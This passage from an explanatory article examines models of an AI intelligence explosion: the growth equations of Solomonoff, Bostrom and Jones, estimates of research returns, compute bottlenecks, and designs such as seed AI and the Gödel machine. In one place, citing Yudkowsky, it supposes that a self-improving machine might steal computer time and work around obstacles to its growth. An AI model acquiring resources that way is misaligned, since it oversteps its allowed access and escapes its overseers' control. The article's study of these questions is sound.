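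None of the three cases levels off. Even with p below 1, the score eventually passes any given level. It would approach a ceiling only if the rate of progress fell to zero as the score neared that ceiling, and nothing in this equation makes that happen.

The equation is also only one way of describing feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers any rule that ties the rate of progress to the current level. Under such a rule, growth reaches infinity on a definite date if the times needed for each small step upwards, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total.

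Some rules give growth that is faster than exponential but still finite at every moment. Suppose the rate of progress equals the level multiplied by its natural logarithm. A score that starts at 2 reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. In the paper's example, the level is the number of AI researchers. If each of them benefits slightly from having more colleagues, progress might depend on the number of researchers times its logarithm. The range of such rules is very narrow, though, and if ideas were slightly harder to find, the process would fall outside it.

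Feedback can also be much weaker. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes a hypothetical machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so its intelligence rises barely faster than a straight line. The post argues that designing machines could plausibly be like chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns, but the comparison doesn't show that machine design works this way.

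### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, a researcher in machine learning, worked out a model with an infinity in it eleven years before Yudkowsky's message. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a project that spends a fixed sum every year on machines as capable as human computer scientists. He made two assumptions:

- The community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows each year by as many machines as the money buys.
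- The cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. With the original human community it halves every four years, so with a community twice as large it would halve every two.

Together they make the community's growth depend mainly on the square of its size, which is the case p = 2. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, Solomonoff calculates that the community's size reaches infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Solving his equation exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. Multiplying the budget by a hundred therefore shortens the time by a factor of less than five, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

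Solomonoff supposed that in about forty years, ten thousand machines, each with the power of a human brain, would cost $100 million. With a budget of $10 million a year, the community would then grow to infinity in about 11 years. He thought infinity was "a bit high" but that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

In Solomonoff's model, the community is ten times its original size about fourteen months before the date when its size becomes infinite, and a hundred times only six weeks before it. Even the hundredfold forecast therefore depends on the equation holding until just before it must fail. Solomonoff knew this, and thought the equation was most likely to fail because computing costs might stop falling. They had kept falling only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough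 new ones coming for several more factors of ten, but admitted that beyond those he was relying on faith.

### Bostrom's model

Solomonoff's model concerns the number of artificial scientists, each about as clever as a person. In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom models the capability of a single system. Its intelligence rises at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more point. For example, if designers apply 100 units of effort a month and each point takes 20 units, the system gains 5 points a month.

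Bostrom expects effort to rise once a project looks promising, but he is less sure about recalcitrance, which might suddenly fall. For instance, a system's general reasoner might at first give worse answers than its specialised parts. Improving the reasoner would have no visible effect until it overtook those parts, after which every improvement would make the system perform better.

Knowledge is another possible source of quick gains. Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within weeks. He says this works only if the machine reaches human level before it has absorbed all that text. Developers trained large language models on much of the Internet from the beginning, so they have already used up a large part of this gain. Hardware gains also depend on where a project starts. A project that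 runs its AI on a personal computer can buy a thousand times as much computing power for about a million dollars, but a project that already fills a supercomputer can't.

To show how fast feedback could be, Bostrom supposes that people outside the system apply constant effort and that its capability doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce these growing gains only if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system by a fixed amount, falls as the system improves. He therefore assumes that recalcitrance halves each time capability doubles. He then adds the system's own effort, which he sets equal to its intelligence. At what he calls the crossover, the system's effort matches the effort from outside.

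Bostrom writes the result as dI/dt = (c + I)I, where c is the outside effort. If the system's intelligence at the crossover counts as 1, the equation becomes:

dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k = ln 2/18 per month, or about 0.0385

The 1 in the brackets is the effort from outside, and the I next to it is the system's own. Without the system's own effort, the equation would give a doubling every 18 months, as Bostrom assumed. With it, the time in months to reach a level I is:

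t = 18 × ln(2I/(1 + I))/ln 2

For I = 2, this gives 7.47 months, which matches Bostrom's 7.5. As I goes to infinity, 2I/(1 + I) approaches 2, so t approaches 18 months, as he says. Bostrom also writes that capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, but the equation gives 17.97, and at 17.9 months the growth is only about 260-fold. The error is harmless, but it shows how much of the growth happens at the very end, since the system reaches a thousand times its crossover level 19 hours before its capability becomes infinite.

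The infinity comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. If recalcitrance instead stays constant from the crossover on, with everything else the same, the system starts out improving at the same speed, but its growth is close to exponential. The first doubling takes 10.5 months instead of 7.5, but a thousandfold gain takes about 13.5 years instead of 18 months.

Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on past progress, which he describes as roughly Moore's law combined with software advances. But Thorstad points out that the chip industry kept up Moore's law only by greatly increasing the labour and money it spent on research. If effort was rising all along, recalcitrance fell more slowly than Bostrom assumed, or didn't fall at all. Bostrom does say that both of his scenarios are only illustrations, and that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is not well known.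 His hyperbola is also not his fastest scenario. According to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a "fast takeoff" takes minutes to days, and a moderate one takes months or years.

### The returns parameter

Economists have an equation that replaces Bostrom's guess about recalcitrance with something people can try to measure. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how researchers produce ideas. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is:

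dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, it can be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work a given computer does when running it. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

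Suppose that no effort goes to waste, so λ is 1. Rearranging the equation then shows that A^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling the total research doubles the square root of A, so A itself becomes four times as large. Two doublings of efficiency for one doubling of cumulative research is a returns parameter, r, of 2. In general, r is λ divided by β. (The Forethought paper uses the letter r for a different number, the exponent p.)

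With a fixed number of human researchers, software would keep improving, but each doubling would take longer than the last, whatever the value of β. If AI does the research instead, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many artificial researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives an equation of the form cI^p, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 when λ is larger than β, or equivalently, when r is above 1.

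Simple arithmetic shows why 1 is the dividing line. Suppose again that λ is 1.

- If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much new research as the last. The workforce has doubled, so the work takes 1.41/2, or 71 percent, as long.
- If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much new research, and twice the workforce does it in the same time.
- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much new research, and twice the workforce needs twice as long.

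The table follows these rules for a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

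If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on. Each takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the whole runaway would be over in 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months.

The threshold is sharp in the mathematics but much less so in practice. A process with r at 0.8 never runs away, yet it makes software a thousand times more efficient in 25 years. With r only slightly above 1, the infinity may be decades away. The value of r can also change. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster as the software improves, r could start at 2 and fall below 1 long before the 41 months were up. Only measurement can settle whether r is above 1 for AI research, and for how long.

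Wasted effort affects the speed even when r stays the same. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last, and the infinity comes after about 75 months instead of 41. Solomonoff suspected that λ might instead be above 1. Two scientists have to communicate through speech and writing, but the parts of one large machine could share everything they know in full detail, so making a machine n times as large might make it far more than n times as productive.

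This model covers gains in efficiency, which make its artificial researchers more numerous but not more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable if the rest of the model holds, but the model already assumes that AI can do all the research and that only research effort limits progress.

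### Why real growth stops short

For growth to reach infinity on a definite date, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes has to shrink towards zero. No real design process can do this, because each new version takes time to build, train or test. The Forethought paper predicts that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would end when the cycles can't get any shorter.

Removing the infinity need not make much difference to people living through the process. Suppose r is 2 and no doubling can take less than a month. The first eight doublings are unaffected, and they make the software 256 times as efficient in a little over 38 months. After that, efficiency doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth. A thousandfold gain takes 40.4 months, compared with 39.7 without the limit, and a millionfold gain takes about 50 months instead of 41.

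Physical limits or a shortage of something such as energy may also put a ceiling on growth. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources. A hyperbolic model could still be right about all but the end of the growth if the ceiling is a million times higher than the starting point, but it will be misleading if the ceiling is only three times higher.

A hyperbola can fit data convincingly and still fail later, as it did for world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at surviving and growing. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* describes how they fitted a simple equation to 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958. In the best fit, growth was roughly proportional to the square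 of the population (p = 2), and the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years.

The forecast did well for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the forecast and its doomsday. But *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, shows the population departing from the forecast curve around 2000. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted doomsday.

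The trouble was visible much earlier in the growth rate. On a curve like this, the percentage growth rate is roughly 100 divided by the number of years left, so the population should have been growing by about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 and 3 percent in 1994. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5 percent by 1994. The total stayed on schedule for so long only because growth had earlier been faster than the curve predicted. A better test of whether a process is running away is therefore whether its doubling time is still getting shorter, since the total can stay close to the curve for decades after the feedback has weakened.

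The date was also less certain than its margin of error suggested. Readers can adjust the curve in the same blog post, and a doomsday of about 2100 with a slightly different exponent also fits reasonably well.

The post attributes the failure to the equation's neglect of finite resources. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but resource limits didn't slow the growth. Growth slowed because people had smaller families, mostly while they were getting richer. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) emphasizes the feedback loop between population and technology, as in Kremer's model. Once population growth slowed, the loop no longer produced new researchers fast enough.

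Population could not have kept following the curve anyway, because children take so long to grow up. Even the fastest-growing countries have rarely grown by more than about 4 percent a year from births, and from about 2002 the equation required the whole world to grow faster than that. Alexander suggests that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers. Copying a program takes far less time than raising a child, so the number of artificial researchers could double much faster than the number of human ones, though still not instantly.

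## Do the returns to AI research fall too fast for a runaway?

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that AI research gets harder as it goes on, but they disagree about how fast. In the model described above, AI that does its own research on fixed hardware runs away only if r is above 1, meaning that software efficiency more than doubles each time total research doubles.

Thorstad doubts that growth could stay fast for long enough to produce a runaway. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that slow steps delay fast ones, that growth approaches physical limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He also thinks the burden of proof falls on people who expect a runaway, because such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

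### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish swim near the surface and are easy to catch, while later ones may take days. In the 1950s, drug companies won American approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but in the 2000s they won less than one.

His main example is the chip industry. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell so much that keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

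These figures imply an r well above 1. If the power of chips doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. Returns did diminish, and a research staff of constant size would have made slower and slower progress. But if the chips had been doing the research, so that each doubling of their power also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up enormously.

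So the eighteenfold fall doesn't count against a runaway in software, but it doesn't support one either, because research may yield less progress in software than in chips, as it clearly did in drugs.

Thorstad adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the growth of the artificial workforce compounds too, and r already compares the two. Evidence that r itself falls would help his case. His argument that AI researchers would draw on the same pool of ideas as human ones is stronger, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it.

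Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This matters because a runaway might not need to last long. Suppose that r starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling of efficiency, so that it is close to 1 after ten doublings. If the first doubling takes 12 months, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 44 months, compared with 40 if r had stayed at 2. But nobody knows whether a thousandfold gain would be enough to produce superintelligence, and Thorstad is mainly arguing against claims that intelligence would grow by several orders of magnitude.

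### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Suppose a research project takes people ten weeks and AI can do nine-tenths of the work. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take one week, so AI can make it at most ten times faster. If AI did its share ten times as fast as people, the project would take 1.9 weeks, which is about five times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and argues that a single step that is hard to speed up could delay the whole process of self-improvement.

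A milder version of this already seems to be happening. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI has made engineering at a leading developer 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times faster, because progress also depends on things other than engineering.

One reply is that the human share of the work, a tenth in the example, could shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and estimates that each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. One doubling would cut a 10 percent share to 4 percent and raise the maximum speedup from AI in the example from 10 times to 25 times.

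The tenfold limit also assumes that more of one kind of work can never make up for less of another, but sometimes it can. For example, a team short of people to run experiments can plan each one more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if the inputs can't replace each other. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Tadepalli's formula gives Thorstad's tenfold limit when the elasticity is 0. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, research capacity could grow about 370-fold before the tenth of the work done by humans stopped it. But he borrowed that value from models of the whole economy, and his range runs from 0 to 0.83.

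Automating more tasks isn't enough for a runaway, because a fixed number of chips would then have to cover more work. In Tadepalli's model, each chip must also do more and more of the automated work, so a runaway still depends on r.

A software runaway by definition uses the hardware that already exists, so it does not depend on overcoming the limits on making better chips. Some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes overheating worse. A new chip factory also costs billions of dollars.

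Software must have limits too, because any task requires some minimum amount of computation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reports tremendous uncertainty about how far those limits lie above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. There is probably a good deal of room for improvement, since a child learns to talk from perhaps a hundred million words, whereas developers train language models on trillions.

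*Lossy self-improvement* gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. AI models are getting much better at each narrow task in building an advanced system, but the whole system becomes more complex and harder to improve. The essay borrows the phrase "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who supported the idea by observing that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence, because patent counts don't measure how much each invention improved anything.

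### Does intelligence lag behind computing power?

The most advanced chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

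Much of this depends on the rating scale. A lead of 400 Elo points in chess means scoring about ten times as many points as the opponent. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a program's rating. The rating rises linearly with each doubling, but the ratio of the program's score to a fixed opponent's grows by 41 percent each time, which is exponential growth. Thorstad is still partly right, because the ratio grows more slowly than computing power. It would keep up only if each doubling added about 120 points.

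Weather forecasts have a similar problem. Small errors in a forecast grow roughly exponentially, so forecasters have to cut the initial error by a constant factor to gain each extra day of useful forecast. The number of useful days can therefore rise linearly while the model improves exponentially.

Tests of AI systems can also make progress look slow. A commenter on *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* pointed out that nobody releases a test that AI systems have already mastered, and that a system near a perfect score has little left to gain. Test scores would therefore level off however fast AI was improving.

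Yudkowsky uses evolution to challenge the general claim that each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it doesn't show how hard the next step would be for an engineer. But it suggests that large gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more effort.

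A runaway depends on how much research an AI system can do, and none of these scales measures that. Efficiency is easier to work with, because doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers.

### Attempts to measure r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency grew in a field with how fast research effort grew. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4.

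Much of the early work came from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who surveyed the methods in 2024 and estimated r for computer chess. In 2025, at Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a new estimate for image recognition. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added one for language models. The table gives these results, several as Tadepalli reports them, and the ranges are not all of the same kind.

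| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

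Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch AI's figures of 1.1 and 3.5 for two kinds of mathematical software, and 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs learn from data. They consider these figures less relevant to advanced AI, and conclude that r is probably above 1.

The data behind these figures are poor. For language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing. This misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which were developed for image recognition and later used in language models. They also had only an average rate of improvement, so they assumed that progress had been steady. Most of the estimates concern the computing power needed to *train* a model, but the number of artificial researchers depends on the computing power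 needed to *run* one.

Tadepalli tries to correct for this by giving the most weight to running costs. He estimates that research staff at the leading developers have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency has to grow faster than that for r to exceed 1. Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Hans Gundlach and colleagues produced a low one by retraining old types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get bigger. Only a 2.6-fold gain over the period was independent of scale.

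At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that this result comes mainly from a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. This seems a good objection, because it is easy to improve quickly on a wasteful model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* gives a more moderate factor of about six a year.

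Comparing each figure with the same growth in research staff shows how much depends on the choice.

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
| Computing power to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Computing power to run a model with a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
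| Computing power to train a model of fixed capability (Epoch AI) | 6 times | 2.1 |
| Catching up with earlier models (MIRI) | 16 to 60 times | 3.2 to 4.8 |

Tadepalli combined four estimates, including the first three in the table, to get his figure of 1.07. He then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible, and a runaway occurred in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of a runaway, since the data are too noisy and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. So we can't yet tell from historical data whether the true figure is above or below 1.

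### Can more thinking replace scarce chips?

Developers find out whether an idea works mainly by training models with and without it. A million artificial researchers might produce a million ideas in a few hours, but they would have to share the same chips to test them. If thinking can't replace experiments, there would be no software runaway even if r, measured in the usual way, were well above 1.

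Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor and computing power can replace each other. They collected figures on staff, salaries and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. As computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. With an elasticity that high, extra research labor could make up for a shortage of chips.

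They then tried a model in which the important input is the number of experiments run at close to the size of the best current systems. These experiments have become more expensive because the best systems have grown so much. They estimated an elasticity of −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

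Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant throughout the data, which therefore can't show how companies behave when that number changes. They admit that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

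Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, examines the sceptical argument. One version of economists' standard formula, with an elasticity of about 0.83, implies that even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That limit would rule out growth to infinity, but it would still allow three decades of software progress at today's pace in a single year. A bottleneck of this kind could therefore prevent a mathematical runaway without making the world any more predictable.

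Ho and Whitfill's calculation is more damaging and doesn't assume a hard bottleneck. They take the middle case, with an elasticity of exactly 1, and estimate that about two-thirds of the leading developers' research spending goes on computing power. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips then increases effective research by only about 26 percent, and r has to be divided by three. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and Tadepalli's falls from 1.07 to 0.36.

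This is the best argument that returns fall too fast, though it doesn't imply that progress would be slow. If r is 1.07 before the correction and no research effort is wasted, each doubling of efficiency would take about one and a half times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency now doubles every six months and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, software would still improve more than twentyfold in the first year. But the correction also makes that starting speed harder to reach. Going six times faster on the same chips would take 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, times as much research labour.

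The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that this has happened throughout the history of AI, so developers could run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu explain why this may not help. An improvement that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for training, so developers can build a more advanced model with the same chips. They can then run only as many experiments at the new model's scale as they could previously run at the old model's scale.

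So the answer depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux of the debate. If ideas that work on a small model reliably work on one a thousand times larger, artificial researchers could test huge numbers of them with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues' result suggests that the most valuable ideas of the past decade were ones whose benefits grew with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats such ideas as a bottleneck that earlier analyses ignored, though it also argues that some of those analyses underestimated software progress. However, an idea that helps most at large scale might still show a small benefit in a small test, and a good researcher might notice it.

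Besides chips, possible shortages include human labour, data and the computing power needed to run the AI researchers themselves (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

The number of researchers may also matter less than the model assumes. Ho and Whitfill point out that under the usual equation, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can plan the next. For related reasons, the futurist Ramez Naam doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains in capability. A few weeks earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he had questioned whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff in the near future.

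### Measurements that would change minds

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a formal curve for the returns it expects, so that it could state which underlying assumptions it thinks history has already ruled out. In Tadepalli's model, the most helpful new measurement would be how quickly the leading models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability. He calculates that knowing this rate alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs in his model, while knowing everything else would remove 24 percent. When he sorted his random combinations by this rate, none of the slowest fifth produced a runaway, but 85 percent of the fastest fifth did.

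That measurement wouldn't settle the dispute over chips, and more historical data might not either, because computing power and algorithms have improved together for years, and it is hard to tell how much one depends on the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress, so their model rules out a software-only runaway.

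Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments instead. A developer could randomly assign similar teams different amounts of computing power and count the useful improvements each team finds. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many, sceptics would lose their best argument. If discoveries fell almost in proportion to the chips, people who expect a software runaway should give up the idea or explain how AI researchers would do better. The improvements would also have to work on the largest models, and very few organisations can afford to check that.

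Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data. They think a runaway would be less likely if most of it does.

The companies already have some of the evidence. Anthropic showed much of it to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of what METR had found most informative because it might help other developers go faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power. If several did so every year, Whitfill and Wu could replace the ratio they had to take from a single news report.

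## What would a designer have to build?

Someone who wanted to start an intelligence explosion would need more than one very good machine. If the arguments so far are right, the designer would need:

1. a method of making AI that keeps working past the human level
2. a system that can do the whole of AI design, including research judgement, which means choosing questions, deciding what evidence would settle them and abandoning failed approaches
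3. a signal that distinguishes a real improvement from a mere change
4. successors that keep the system's aims and its ability to improve
5. enough computing power and energy to build and test each generation

Good proposed building a huge neural network that people would teach like a child, but his proposal does not explain how the machine would tell a better design from a worse one. Researchers now give that problem much more attention. According to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, reliable self-improvement requires choosing the right parts to change and having valid signals to guide the changes.

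### Seed AI

Yudkowsky calls the starting system "seed AI". The designer writes a program that can grow into a finished mind by improving itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that the improvement has to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on some task. A translation program that learns from corrections becomes a better translator, but it may learn no faster than before. If it also rewrote its learning algorithm so that it needed fewer corrections next time, it would be a little more like a seed.

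Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky thought a far less capable machine would be enough. Such a machine needs only to meet the feedback condition from his comparison with nuclear fission, which is that each improvement leads to at least one more like it. For a fast explosion, the improvements must also come quickly, which could happen if the machine rewrote its own software, or bought or stole time on existing computers.

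Chalmers points out that the seed could in principle be less intelligent than a human. If a fairly stupid system could design a slightly better one, and so on, the series would eventually pass the human level. Evolution is an indirect example, since it produced people from much less intelligent animals. But humans are still the clearest case of a system able to amplify intelligence, and Chalmers doesn't think it obvious that anything less intelligent could do it. A weak designer would probably have to make up for its lack of insight by trying an enormous number of changes, as evolution did, and would need a way to identify which changes had helped.

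The method also has to work past the human level, and imitation alone may not, because a program that only copies human engineers has no examples of anything better than their best work. A program that learns from results can improve beyond that level. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any human player.

The designer also needs enough chips and electricity to test each new design, and a shortage could hold up the whole process. But Yudkowsky notes that an intelligent system would look for ways around an obstacle, unlike the uranium bricks in a reactor, which don't try to push out the rod damping their reaction.

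### Can anything design something more complex than itself?

A common objection is that a series of ever better designers is impossible because a machine can only make things simpler than itself. In the late 1940s, von Neumann took seriously the puzzle of why artificial machines seemed to make only simpler things, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complex ones.

He answered, in a passage Zhang and colleagues quote, that there is a critical size below which the process degenerates, because each machine makes a simpler one. Above that size, the process can become "explosive" if someone arranges it properly, with each machine making others more complex than itself.

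Von Neumann's design for a machine that reproduces itself has two parts, a builder and a tape that describes the builder. The builder follows the tape to make a second builder, then copies the tape and gives it to the new machine. The tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, because the builder just copies it. A change to the tape changes the next machine, which may be more complex. Living things do much the same with DNA. Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely (he described it as "the potentiality to do things"), so he couldn't say what the critical size was.

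A stricter version of the objection is true, but it doesn't rule out a designer building something more capable than itself. Mathematicians can measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, a program running on its own can't produce anything much more complex than itself, because the program is already a description of whatever it produces. But this kind of complexity is different from ability. A fairly short program containing the rules of chess and a method for learning from games can produce a player that beats the people who wrote it. The limit also doesn't apply to a designer that runs experiments, because it takes in new information from the world.

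Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may face a similar threshold, which depends on introspection, the capacity to simulate and evaluate one's own workings. They find only partial introspection in current models. Introspection may matter for a system that edits its own network directly. But people have built AI systems without being able to inspect their own neurons, and a model that trains its successor from scratch likewise needs to understand the training method, which it can read as ordinary code.

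### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out a design in which a program improves itself only by proof. The machine in Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works in four steps:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, which may be quite poor, and another that searches for proofs.
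2. The designer supplies axioms, statements that the machine may take for granted. They describe the hardware, the cost of each computation, whatever is known about the environment, the machine's own starting code, and its goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible over the rest of its life.
3. The searcher produces possible rewrites together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof of a "target theorem", which states that making this rewrite now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone.
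4. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

The code can contain a full description of itself, since programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that such a machine won't miss a better rewrite by taking the first one that helps. If the machine leaves its code alone, the search goes on, so the value of waiting includes the value of any better rewrite the search would find later. Suppose one rewrite would earn 100 points over the rest of the machine's life, but in another hour the search would find one worth 120, even allowing for the delay. Waiting is then worth 120 points, so the claim that rewriting now is better is false, and a machine with sound axioms can't prove it.

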